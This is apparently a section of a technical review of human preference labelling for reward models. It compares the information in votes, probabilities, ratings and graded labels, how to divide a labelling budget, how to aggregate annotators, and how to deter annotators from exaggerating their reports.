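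The figure of 24 votes depends on an annotator knowing her own probability and voting at random according to it. Her votes could instead vary because she forms a rough impression of how much better A is, based on what she happens to notice, and votes for whichever answer that impression favours. A more detailed label would then describe the same rough impression, including its errors.

The graded-label model of Afsharrad and colleagues is equivalent to adding random noise to the true reward gap and reporting which interval the result falls in. The next table shows the Fisher information of such labels, converted into votes, for five grades with cut points at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.

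| Probability of choosing A | Votes per label, five grades | Votes per label, exact impression |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 70% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 4.3 | 7.0 |

Even an exact report of the impression carries only 1/3 of a unit of information, compared with 1/4 for a vote on an evenly matched pair. For a pair at 60%, a report is therefore worth about 1.4 votes instead of 24. Rich labels still help on lopsided pairs, because a label like "much better" indicates roughly how large the difference is, which a vote can't do.

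The truth is probably a mixture. Collins and colleagues found small changes when people labelled the same photograph twice, which suggests that reports can be consistent. But a person's impression can also be consistently wrong. That error then counts as disagreement between people, and asking the same person again won't reveal it.

### Ratings compared with choices

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compared asking people for numbers with asking them for choices, both in theory and in experiments. They used the Thurstone model, in which a person perceives the true difference between two items plus normally distributed noise, and chooses according to the sign of the result. In a numerical version, the person reports the noisy difference. If the noise is the same in both versions and the items are nearly equal, a number carries π/2, or about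 1.57, times as much Fisher information as a choice. For such pairs, a number is therefore more informative than a choice only if asking for it increases the noise's standard deviation by less than about 25%.

Their main comparison is with ratings of one item at a time. Suppose there are d items and n ratings, spread evenly. Each item gets n/d ratings, so its expected squared error is

σ_c² · d/n

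where σ_c is the standard deviation of the rating noise. For n choices, with noise σ, the best achievable error lies between two constants times σ² · d/n. Doubling n halves the error either way. In this setting, richer labels save a fixed proportion of the labels, and that proportion doesn't grow with the dataset.

The theory barely constrains the size of the proportion. An earlier version by Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, gives explicit constants, but if σ = 1 and the items' qualities lie between −1 and 1, the upper bound for choices is more than 500 million times the lower bound. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they would need tighter constants to find the exact point where ratings become better.

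Their experiments are more informative. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each person to rate items or choose between them. They then turned the ratings into choices by taking the higher-rated item in each pair as the choice.

| Task | Error in direct choices | Error in choices derived from ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
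| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |

Direct choices had lower error in six of the seven tasks. These results suggest that people compare items in some more direct way than rating each one and comparing the two numbers. If they were comparing ratings, asking for those ratings would not increase the error. Rating the items also took 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as choosing between them.

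Judging taglines and search results are the tasks most like judging a model's answers. These tasks have no correct answer, so "error" means how often people disagreed. The differences in error were small and went in opposite directions on the two tasks.

Shah and colleagues also estimated the items' true values from five people's data at a time. For distances, the squared error was 0.168 with choices and 0.330 with ratings. For piano notes, it was 0.444 with choices and 0.508 with ratings, and for spelling mistakes, it was 0.358 with choices and 0.350 with ratings. Choices recovered the order of the items better in all three tasks.

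This is a reason for caution about numerical feedback, but it doesn't test probabilities directly. An annotator who says "70% for A" looks at both answers and gives one number, whereas a choice derived from ratings combines the errors of two separate judgments. Shah and colleagues analysed numerical reports of differences mathematically but didn't collect any. Their advice still applies, which is to collect a few labels of each kind where the truth is known and measure the noise before choosing which kind to use.

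### Graded labels in reward training

Liu and colleagues asked whether graded labels help a reward model generalise to new pairs. Their theorem uses *Rademacher complexity*, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. It gives each training example a random sign ε, either +1 or −1, and finds the model that makes the signed average of the losses as large as possible:

complexity = E[ max over models of (1/n) · Σᵢ εᵢ · loss(Zᵢ, model) ]

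A lower complexity gives a stronger guarantee that a low training loss means a low loss on new data.

They prove that graded labels never have a higher complexity than votes, provided both average to the share of people who prefer A. The proof uses a weighted coin toss to turn a graded label into a vote. For example, a label of 0.75 becomes a 1 with probability 75% and a 0 otherwise. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so the loss at 0.75 equals the average loss over the coin tosses. Choosing the worst model separately for each toss gives an average at least as high as choosing one model for all of them, so the complexity for votes is at least as high as for graded labels.

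The theorem doesn't quantify the reduction in complexity, which could be zero. But the reduction can be calculated from how Liu and colleagues generate labels. If the true share m lies between two neighbouring grades a and b, they draw one of those grades at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average is m. The variance is then (b − m)(m − a). For votes, a = 0 and b = 1, so the variance is m(1 − m).

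| Share who prefer A | Votes per label, grades 0, 0.5, 1 | Votes per label, grades 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 12 |
| 70% | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 90% | 2.25 | 9 |

Adding one middle grade removes most of the variance. At 60%, it cuts the variance from 0.24 to 0.04, and two more grades cut it to 0.02. These figures are a best case because real annotators have no reason to split between neighbouring grades in exactly the right proportions.

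Liu and colleagues tested the idea on about 80,000 pairs. They treated the probabilities from a large reward model as the truth, rather than asking people, and used those probabilities to simulate votes, three-grade labels and five-grade labels. They then trained two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, five times on each kind of label. The table shows how often the models picked the better answer on RewardBench, whose pairs differ from those in training.

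| Label | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three grades | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five grades | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

As in the variance calculation, most of the benefit came from the first extra grade. Three grades gave about two thirds of the total improvement for Llama and three quarters for Gemma. But on new pairs from the dataset used for training, every kind of label gave between 93% and 94% accuracy, and most of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

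The experiment doesn't show how many labels the finer grades saved, because every model trained on the same number of pairs. Measuring the saving would require finding how many votes match a given number of graded labels. The simulated labels also satisfied the unbiasedness assumption by design. Even with exact probabilities, Llama was wrong on 18% of RewardBench pairs, so better labels can remove only part of a reward model's error.

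In another experiment, they kept the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied how many were ties, labelled 0.5.

| Share of ties | Llama, same dataset | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, same dataset | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

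Replacing up to three quarters of the votes with ties slightly improved accuracy on the same dataset and had mixed effects on RewardBench. Training on only ties failed, because a model can fit them perfectly by giving every answer the same score.

Ties had a much larger effect on calibration. Without them, Gemma's cross-entropy against the true probabilities was 6.48, far worse than the 0.69 it would get by always answering 50%. With 25% ties, it was 0.60. A tie sets a target gap of zero, which stops the model from pushing all its scores apart. Most of the pipelines that Kagrecha and colleagues examined discarded ties, but this result is a reason to keep them.

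### The bounds of Park and colleagues

Park and colleagues prove how much data is enough to train a language model on several people's combined rewards. There are N people who each make n comparisons, and their rewards have the same form as in the personalized models, with k shared features and separate weights for each person. With probability at least 1 − δ, the trained model's average combined reward falls short of a target model's by at most

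√( c · C² · [ k·κ²·log(M)/(N·n) + ξ²·(k + log(N/δ))/(η²·n) + λB² ] )

The factor C measures how poorly the compared answers cover the kinds of answers that the target model writes. It is large if the target model writes answers unlike any that people compared. The constant c depends on α, the parameter of the rule for combining rewards, but Park and colleagues don't give its value. The three terms in the square brackets represent separate sources of error.

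| Term | Source of error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| k·κ²·log(M)/(N·n) | Learning the shared features | More people, or more comparisons from each |
| ξ²·(k + log(N/δ))/(η²·n) | Learning each person's own weights | More comparisons from each person |
| λB² | Regularisation | A smaller λ |

Here M reflects how many different reward functions the model could represent, adjusted for N and δ, and B limits the size of each person's weights. Recruiting more people does not reduce the error in each person's weights, because one person's choices don't reveal another's tastes.

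The other symbols depend on how people choose. If rewards lie between −R and R, the largest possible gap is 2R. Under the Bradley–Terry model, η is the value of p(1 − p) at that gap. This is the information in the least informative possible vote. The value of ξ is at most 1. By definition, κ is 1/η, although Park and colleagues mistakenly print the same value for κ and η.

The bound contains the factor 1/η², which is 91 when R = 1 and about 164,000 when R = 3. Shah and colleagues' 2014 upper bound for Bradley–Terry choices contains the same factor. Their bound for numerical reports of differences doesn't, because they assume the noise in those reports doesn't grow with the difference.

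With 1,000 people, 10 features, R = 1, δ = 0.05, and C and c set to 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 would take about 180,000 comparisons from each person, counting only the term for personal weights. This guarantee is cautious, and training may need far fewer comparisons in practice, so the bound is useful for showing how the error shrinks but not for deciding how many comparisons to collect.

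Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For some sets of rewards and comparisons, every possible method has a shortfall of at least

constant · Λ · √(k/n)

where Λ is the largest value that the coverage factor may take. The result requires more than six features, Λ of at least 2 and enough comparisons. Both bounds shrink as 1/√n, so no method that learns from votes can improve on that rate in the worst case. The bounds still differ in other ways. The lower one does not contain 1/η, and if the shared features are linear, the upper one is larger by an extra factor of √k.

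Both theorems concern binary comparisons. Park and colleagues give no sample-complexity result for probabilistic opinions, so we cannot tell from their bounds how many labels such opinions save. The lower bound doesn't apply to probabilistic feedback either. If the 10 features are known, and an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model and states her probabilities exactly, each probability gives one linear equation for her weights, so 10 well-chosen comparisons determine them all. With noisy reports, the error would again shrink as 1/√n, but it could be much smaller for the same number of labels.

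### Newer bounds

The largest theoretical saving comes from *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which considers K candidate solutions to the same problem. It proves that ranking them all from randomly chosen pairs takes at least on the order of K² log K comparisons, and it puts the advantage of numerical scores at a factor of about K log K. For eight candidates, seeing every pair of neighbours in the ranking would take about 73 random comparisons on average, compared with 8 scores.

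Much of this advantage disappears when the pairs are chosen well. A sorting algorithm that picks each comparison based on earlier results needs a number of comparisons proportional to K log K, so scoring reduces the number of labels by a factor of only about log K. Eight candidates have 40,320 possible orders, so no method can guarantee the correct ranking with fewer than 16 comparisons, which is twice the number of scores. The calculation also assumes that scores and comparisons contain no errors, but the experiments of Shah and colleagues suggest that scores are often noisier.

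Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, find an even smaller advantage for numerical feedback. In their setting, a learner repeatedly chooses two options, sees which one wins under the Bradley–Terry model, and tries to avoid offering poor options. They prove that learning from these comparisons is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly, probably because a good learner soon compares only strong options with similar rewards, where each comparison is most informative. The result concerns how the learner's losses grow over time, so it doesn't rule out numerical feedback saving labels by a constant factor. It also doesn't cover a fixed dataset with many pairs in which one option is clearly better.

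Annotators also make some labels more carefully than others. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) multiplies the reward gap by an attention level β before applying the logistic function. For pairs with nearly equal rewards, the information in a vote is proportional to β², so halving an annotator's attention cuts the information to a quarter. If asking for a probability makes people read more carefully, it could reduce the number of labels needed even if the developer later rounds every answer to a vote. But if it tires them, the loss of attention could cancel the gain from the extra information in a probability.

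## How should a fixed labelling budget be spent?

A developer with a fixed budget can collect votes on more pairs of answers, ask more annotators about each pair, or pay for finer-grained judgments than votes. In theory, labelling new pairs is better for training a reward model than collecting more votes on the same pairs, and the limited evidence mostly supports this. Coyne observes that developers make strikingly different choices about annotation and often don't give their reasons.

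### A cost formula

The total cost depends on how many pairs the developer prepares and how many judgments each one gets:

budget = n · (g + K · ρ · c)

Here n is the number of pairs, g is the cost of preparing each pair, K is the number of annotators per pair, and c is the cost of a vote. The multiplier ρ is 1 for votes and higher for finer judgments. It comes from *Labels or Preferences?* (2026), in which a preference costs 1 and a preference plus a more informative label costs ρ.

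*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates that labelling a pair costs $0.10 to $0.70 and takes between 10 seconds and 5 minutes. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites $0.67 for a human preference label from Google Cloud's annotation service.

Suppose a developer wants to learn how often people prefer the longer of two answers, which is the kind of pattern a reward model picks up from many pairs. The variance of the estimate is

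(T + E/K) / n

where T is the variance of the true share from pair to pair, and E is the variance of a single judgment around its own pair's share. Extra annotators reduce only the second term, while extra pairs reduce both.

Suppose the budget is $6,700, each vote costs $0.67 and preparing a pair costs almost nothing. On average, 60% of people prefer the longer answer, but this share has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across pairs. Then T = 0.2² = 0.04 and, for votes, E = 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.04 = 0.20. For stated probabilities, assume E = 0.05, with 0.04 from disagreement between people and 0.01 from reporting noise.

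| Plan | Pairs | Typical error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per pair | 10,000 | 0.49 |
| Five votes per pair | 2,000 | 0.63 |
| One probability per pair, costing 11% more than a vote | 9,009 | 0.32 |
| One probability per pair, costing twice as much as a vote | 5,000 | 0.42 |

With these numbers, probabilities are worth buying over votes until they cost about 2.7 times as much. If annotators were each certain of their answer and differed only from one another, paying extra for probabilities would waste money.

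Minimising the variance for a given budget gives the best number of annotators per pair:

K = √( (E/T) · g/(ρc) )

When a language model writes both answers for a fraction of a cent, the formula gives less than one vote per pair, so the developer should ask one annotator about each pair. If a doctor has to write each prompt for $6.70, ten times the price of a vote, the formula gives about seven votes per pair. The typical error is then 1.08 points, compared with 1.62 for one vote per pair.

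### More pairs or more annotators per pair?

Few studies of preference learning have compared labelling each pair several times with labelling more pairs once, at equal cost. The closest is *Judging with Confidence*, in which Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained language models to predict what share of a population would prefer one answer to another. They spent 50,000 labels either as ten on each of 5,000 pairs or as one on each of 50,000 pairs.

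With ten labels per pair, they used supervised training on the average label. With one label per pair, they used reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for stating probabilities close to the labels. They tried both a Brier reward, which is based on squared error, and a logarithmic reward. The table shows the mean squared error of the predicted shares, so lower is better.

| Training | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
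|---|---|---|
| Ten labels per pair | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Ten labels per pair, with written reasoning | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| One label per pair, Brier reward | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| One label per pair, logarithmic reward | 0.093 | 0.119 |

Li and colleagues conclude that more varied pairs help more than cleaner labels. That fits the Brier results, but on Qwen the logarithmic reward did worse than either version with ten labels. Because the training method changed along with the allocation, the experiment can't separate their effects. All the training labels came from Gemini 2.5 Flash playing randomly chosen personas, which may disagree less than people do, or in different ways.

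The MultiPref dataset allows a cleaner test with human labels, because it has four annotations for each of 10,461 pairs, two from experts and two from crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses one randomly chosen annotation per pair to imitate typical preference data. A researcher could train one model that way and another, with the same method, on all four annotations for a quarter of the pairs. No published study appears to report this comparison.

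Studies of other human labels show that extra opinions quickly lose value. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) used three datasets in which several people had labelled the emotion in each line of a dialogue. It measured how much revealing some people's labels helped to predict another person's label for the same line. The second label revealed improved the prediction only 32% to 38% as much as the first.

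Studies of model evaluation differ on whether to rate more items or collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reports that rating each document once gave more stable results than rating half as many documents twice. But *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) finds that, for a fixed total number of responses, collecting as many as 100 per item can make a comparison between two models more reproducible. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item for DICES, a dataset of chatbot safety ratings, rose from 40 to 100 once the analysis allowed for each rater's habits across items.

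These results may differ because the studies measure different things. Random errors in quality ratings largely cancel when a researcher averages over many documents. But when a researcher checks each model's output against people's responses to the same item, a noisy "correct" answer can count against the better model. Adding equally noisy items doesn't remove that bias. A developer might therefore collect one label for each of many training pairs, and many labels for each item in a smaller test set.

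### Which pairs are worth labelling?

Adding preference pairs helps only if they are informative. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set barely improved the reward model, while curated additions improved it steadily.

A developer can also let an algorithm choose the next comparison. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) tested several ways of ranking 100 items. A method modelled on Swiss-system chess tournaments, in which the algorithm picks the most informative pairings, did best for most budgets up to about 15,000 comparisons. The 100 items form only 4,950 pairs, so 15,000 comparisons is about three per pair, more than most developers could afford.

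Actively choosing which comparisons to label may not work as well when many people supply the labels. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), this often helped with a single simulated annotator, but with crowdsourced human labels no method did better than it did with randomly chosen comparisons. The researchers suspect that the crowdsourced labels mixed several sets of preferences, which their models couldn't represent.

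*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends putting more effort into each label when human labels are scarce, by having annotators pick the best of N answers. Finding the best answer through pairwise comparisons takes N − 1 of them. The paper gives the figure as at most log₂ N, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. With eight answers, an annotator would need seven comparisons rather than three. The method therefore takes more effort than the paper suggests, unless people can pick the best answer at a glance, as they sometimes can with images.

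### Learning how to combine people's answers

When a developer asks several people about each item, averaging may not be the best way to combine their answers. Kagrecha and colleagues tested an alternative on 1,020 questions about social attitudes, such as how comfortable people feel discussing politics with relatives of other generations at holiday gatherings. A language model wrote the questions, and 39 Thai crowdworkers answered every one on an 11-point scale from −5 to +5.

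The aim was to predict a population's answers from those of a few people. The researchers let their methods use answers from 20 of the crowdworkers, while the other 19 stood in for the population. The simpler method was *regularized averaging*. For each point on the scale, it takes the share of people who answered at or below that point and moves it towards the typical share across all questions:

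prediction = γ · (typical share) + (1 − γ) · (share among the K people asked)

The researchers tuned γ separately for each K. Their other method was a learned aggregator, a small neural network that takes the K people's scores and predicts the distribution of the other group's answers. They trained it on four fifths of the questions at a time and tested it on the remaining fifth.

They then calculated how many fewer people the network needed to match regularized averaging. The last column covers a task closer to reward modelling, predicting only the share of people who lean each way.

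| Scale | Fewer people needed, whole distribution | Fewer people needed, share leaning each way |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | almost none | almost none |
| 5 points | 44% | 29% |
| 11 points | 54% | 36% |

On the 5-point scale, the network needed about 10 people to match an average of 18. On the 2-point scale, it needed about 17.

Averaging loses information because it ignores how far each score is from the cut-off. Suppose five people answer one question with 1, 1, 1, −4 and −5, and another with 5, 5, 4, −1 and −1. In both cases 60% are in favour, so averaging gives both questions the same share. But the mean scores are −1.2 and 2.4. If scores in the population follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the estimates from those means are 34% in favour on the first question and 79% on the second. A vote doesn't record the distance from the cut-off, which explains why the network had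 almost no advantage on the 2-point scale.

If scores follow the bell curve, opinion is evenly split and the standard deviation is known, estimating the share in favour from the mean score takes 36% (1 − 2/π) fewer people than counting who is in favour. The saving on the 11-point scale is the same, but this is partly a coincidence, because the network could also learn each person's habits. If someone is usually harsh, a −1 from her may be a good sign.

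### What the saving is worth

The percentages leave out the scores needed to train the network, which come from the people who stand in for the population. Kagrecha and colleagues include these scores in an example with 10,000 questions. Regularized averaging with 20 scores per question uses 200,000 scores. With a saving of 29%, the network needs about 14 scores per question, or 140,000, plus 20,000 training scores from 20 more people on each of 1,000 questions. The total of 160,000 is 20% less than regularized averaging uses.

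For N questions, the network requires 14N + 20,000 scores and averaging requires 20N, so the network requires fewer scores only above about 3,300 questions. The reduction approaches 30% as N grows.

Whether the network saves labels also depends on how many people the developer would otherwise ask about each pair. Preference datasets rarely have 20 labels per pair. With five labels on each of 10,000 pairs, averaging uses 50,000 labels. A 29% saving would reduce five people to 3.55, rounded up to four, so the network would use 40,000 labels plus the 20,000 for training, which is 10,000 more than averaging. With only one label per pair, there is nothing for a method of this kind to combine.

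The evidence comes from a single dataset of survey questions, with no comparisons of model outputs. Kagrecha and colleagues assumed that labels of equal quality would produce equally good reward models, without training any. Every crowdworker answered every question, whereas annotators usually label different subsets. For missing answers, they suggest giving the network a record of whose answers are missing or, when many are missing, information about the question and the people, but they didn't test either approach.

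The binary and 5-point data were converted from the 11-point answers, with neutral scores randomly assigned to either side of the binary scale. People asked directly for a yes or no might have answered differently. The experiment therefore shows how much information the conversion removes, but not whether an 11-point question is worth asking if it takes longer to answer.

### When to merge labels before training

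If every pair has the same number of votes, averaging each pair's votes before training with cross-entropy gives the same result as training on the individual votes, but merging them into a majority label changes the result. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses the effect of majority labels in a model where an item's score is a weighted sum of its features. All annotators perceive the same score, and the further it is from zero, the more likely they are to vote for the better side.

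They studied how accurately training recovers the direction of the weights, which determines the side the model favours. The table gives their results for n items with K votes each when the features follow a bell curve. The last column compares one vote per item with four votes on each of a quarter as many items.

| Labels used | Assumed voting curve | Variance proportional to | Effect of four votes per item at equal cost |
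|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | correct | 1/(n·K) | no change |
| Every vote | wrong | 1/n, for large K | up to 4 times the variance |
| Majority vote | correct or wrong | 1/(n·√K), for large K | about twice the variance |

In this model, a second vote on the same item is never worth more than a vote on a new item. The two are equally valuable only if the developer keeps every vote and knows how an item's score determines the chance of each vote.

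Majority voting loses information because different large groups would nearly always reach the same verdict on an item unless opinion is close to a tie. With K labellers per item, the result is in doubt for only about 1/√K of items, and only those help to locate the boundary between the two sides. The loss is smaller when more of the items are close calls.

Majority labels also make the model overconfident. If 60% of people prefer A, the majority vote favours A 68% of the time with five people and 85% of the time with 25. A reward model trained on these votes learns 68% or 85% instead of 60%. The learned reward gaps grow in proportion to √K, where K is the number of people who label each comparison, so asking more people makes calibration worse.

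Majority voting has an advantage when the assumed voting curve, such as the Bradley–Terry formula, is wrong. Training on every vote then leaves an error that more votes per item can't remove, whereas the majority label still becomes more reliable as more people vote. A developer who already has many votes per item and doesn't trust the formula may do better with majority labels, at least for predicting which answer people prefer.

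Cheng and colleagues tested their predictions on 108 photographs of two similar species of blue bird, each with 39 labels from crowdworkers. Training on every label gave better accuracy and calibration than majority voting. On CIFAR-10H, the two methods performed about equally, because people were unanimous on more than 80% of the images. Training on every label did help on the 441 images with at most 90% agreement.

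Since extra votes matter mainly on disputed items, a developer might collect two votes per pair and ask for a third only if they differ. Merging each pair's votes into a single share before training then causes a small bias. If 60% of people prefer A, the average share for A is 61.6%. The third vote goes to A 60% of the time, which raises the disputed pairs from 50% to an average of 53.3%, but the unanimous pairs get no third vote, which would have lowered their average. Training on every vote separately gives the correct 60%.

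### Estimating each annotator's reliability

People differ greatly in how steady their judgments are. Kagrecha and colleagues repeated 22 questions and found that the average change in score ranged from 0.45 points for the steadiest crowdworker to 4.18 for the least steady. Giving these two workers' scores equal weight wastes some of the budget.

The classic way to estimate reliability without knowing the right answers is a 1979 method by Dawid and Skene. It starts by treating majority votes as correct and counts how often each annotator gives each label when the supposed truth is A or B. It then uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each possible truth:

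P(truth is t) ∝ π(t) × C₁(t, y₁) × … × C_K(t, y_K)

where π(t) is how common t is overall, yⱼ is annotator j's label, and Cⱼ(t, y) is the rate at which she answers y when the truth is t. The method repeats the two steps until the numbers settle. *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) reports that on photographs with simulated labelling errors, a method of this type often left fewer wrong labels than majority voting, but took much longer to run.

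Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the idea to DPO. They use the Dawid–Skene probabilities to choose the winner of each pair and drop any pair that the method considers a tie. They then give each remaining pair a weight that rises with agreement among reliable annotators:

weight = ½ · (tanh((1 − H)/λ) + 1)

Here H is the entropy of the votes in bits, with each vote weighted by the annotator's reliability. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 for an even split. The parameter λ controls how quickly the weight rises. Huang and colleagues report that the method improved on standard baselines.

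The formula has a limited effect because the weight can never fall below one half, so an evenly split pair still counts at least half as much as a unanimous one. The label and its weight can also contradict each other. Suppose an annotator who is right 90% of the time votes for A and two who are right 60% of the time vote for B. The Dawid–Skene formula gives A a probability of 80%, so the pair is labelled A, but the reliability-weighted votes favour B by 57% to 43%. The model is then trained to prefer A, with a weight based on a slight majority for B.

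Cheng and colleagues analysed a method that trains on every vote separately and multiplies the item's score by a reliability parameter for each annotator, as in the extension of Bradley–Terry described earlier. If the reliability estimates become accurate as data accumulate, the variance again falls as 1/K. In their experiment with simulated annotators, training on every vote worked best even without reliability estimates, followed by Dawid–Skene probabilities, Dawid–Skene hard labels and majority votes. The simulation gave this method an advantage because the votes followed the formula it assumes.

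Estimating reliability requires several people to label some of the same pairs, which leaves less money for new pairs. Suppose 50 annotators supply the 10,000 votes in the first example, and all of them judge the same 40 pairs. This uses 2,000 votes and estimates each annotator's accuracy with a standard error of about 7 percentage points, if that accuracy is 70%. The remaining 8,000 votes go to new pairs, so the typical error rises from 0.49 to about 0.55 points unless the reliability estimates make up the difference. A developer could also use these estimates to send more work to the better annotators. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that choose the annotator whose expertise should help most with each comparison.

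All these methods assume that each pair has one true answer, so they can treat unusual tastes as errors. Suppose most annotators like short answers, and two who like long ones agree with the majority only 20% of the time. Dawid–Skene would estimate that these two are usually "wrong" and count each of their votes for a long answer as evidence for the short one, multiplying the odds in its favour by 0.8/0.2 = 4. Huang and colleagues describe their "true preference" as a statistical summary rather than a single correct answer, but their formula still reverses such votes. A developer can reduce this risk by estimating reliability only on pairs with a checkable answer, such as those where one response contains a factual error.

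## Can annotators distort the pool, and can that be prevented?

An annotator who knows how the developer combines reports can often pull the result towards her own opinion by overstating it. Some pooling rules remove the incentive to overstate, and a suitable system of charges can too, but both have drawbacks. Neither solves the more ordinary problem of annotators who don't pay attention.

### How exaggeration pays

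Suppose five annotators judge a pair of answers, A and B. One believes there is a 60% chance that A is better, and the other four report 20%. The first annotator wants the pooled probability to be as close to 60% as possible.

| Rule | Result if she reports 60% | Her best report | Result of her best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.28 | 100% | 0.36 |
| Geometric | 0.26 | 99.95% | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.33 | 86.7% | 0.60 |
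| Maximum | 0.43 | 100% | 0.56 |
| Median | 0.20 | 60% | 0.20 |

The linear pool limits the damage. The annotator has a fifth of the weight, so raising her report by 40 points raises the result by 8. With 100 annotators, it would rise by only 0.4 points. The geometric pool has no such limit, because log-odds can be as large as she likes. She can get the result she wants by reporting odds of 1,944 to 1. A developer can reduce this influence by capping the reports. If the form accepts nothing above 99%, the highest result she can get is 45%.

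The minimum-rule case comes from Park and colleagues. An annotator who reports 13/15, or 86.7%, gets a pooled probability of exactly 60% however many people disagree with her, because she alone supplies the lowest probability for B.

The other four can exaggerate too. If everyone plays strategically under the linear pool, she reports 100%, they report 0%, and the result is 20%, which is what the four wanted. The developer then receives plain votes instead of the probabilities it asked for.

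She can't gain under the median, because any report above 20% leaves the middle value where it is. But many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so that one annotator determines the median. A coordinated majority can also control the median. With an even number of annotators, the usual practice of averaging the two middle values restores the incentive to exaggerate. If the reports are 20%, 20%, 60% and 80%, the average is 40%, but the third person can raise it to 50% by reporting 80%. Always taking the lower middle value removes this incentive.

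### Charging annotators for their influence

Park and colleagues propose a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and public projects. Each annotator pays for the harm that her report does to the others. The developer picks the pool with the smallest total distance from everyone's reports, then charges annotator i

cᵢ = Σⱼ d(Pⱼ, pool) − min over q of Σⱼ d(Pⱼ, q)

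where both sums leave out annotator i. The first sum is the others' distance from the actual pool, and the second is the smallest distance they could have had without her.

Suppose three annotators believe A deserves 20%, 20% and 60% respectively, and d is the squared difference, which makes the pool linear. The third annotator's total loss is her own distance from the pool plus the charge.

| Her report | Pool | Her distance | Charge | Total cost |
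|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 60% (honest) | 0.333 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 100% | 0.467 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

Exaggerating brings the pool closer to her opinion, but the charge rises by more than she gains. This holds in general because the second sum in the formula doesn't depend on her report. Her total loss is therefore her own distance plus the others' distance, minus a constant. If she reports honestly, the developer minimises this total, so no false report can do better.

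To extend the result to the other power pools, Park and colleagues pair each α with its own distance. For α = 0, the geometric pool, they use KL divergence but define it as KL(opinion‖pool). That direction gives the linear pool, as derived earlier, so the theorem needs KL(pool‖opinion) instead. The mistake would matter in practice because, if a developer used the geometric pool but measured every annotator's distance by KL(opinion‖pool), the third annotator would do best to report 67%. The theorem also doesn't cover the minimum rule, which their own example of manipulation uses, because the distances are defined only for finite α.

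The mechanism assumes the developer knows what annotators care about and how much it is worth to them in money. If the third annotator cares three times as much about the result as the charge assumes, her best report is 92%. If she cares only about her pay, her best report is 20%, because she is charged nothing for agreeing with the others. Charging annotators who don't care about the result would therefore teach them to guess what everyone else will say.

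Annotators who honestly disagree with the others also pay more. In the example, the third annotator pays 0.036 for telling the truth, while the other two pay 0.009 each. People with unusual tastes might stop taking part, and the pool would then no longer represent them.

Groups of annotators can also get around the charge by coordinating their reports. Suppose one annotator believes 20% and two believe 60%. If the two who believe 60% report honestly, each has a total cost of 0.027. If they agree to report 80%, the pool moves to exactly 60% and each one's total cost falls to 0.020.

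Park and colleagues think charging annotators is feasible. They suggest that a government agency could tax annotators, or that a large company could use personalised negative payments. A company could presumably deduct the charge from a fixed wage without changing the incentives. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues object in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that financial incentives are often impractical.

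### Rules that need no payments

A rule is *strategyproof*, or truthful, if nobody can gain by misreporting. In 1980, Hervé Moulin worked out which rules are strategyproof for two answers, assuming that people like a result less the further it moves from their ideal in either direction. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) applies his theorem to dividing a budget, which is mathematically the same as dividing 100% among answers. With two answers, a rule that treats all n people alike and has no sudden jumps is strategyproof exactly when it takes the median of their n reports and n + 1 fixed numbers, called *phantoms*.

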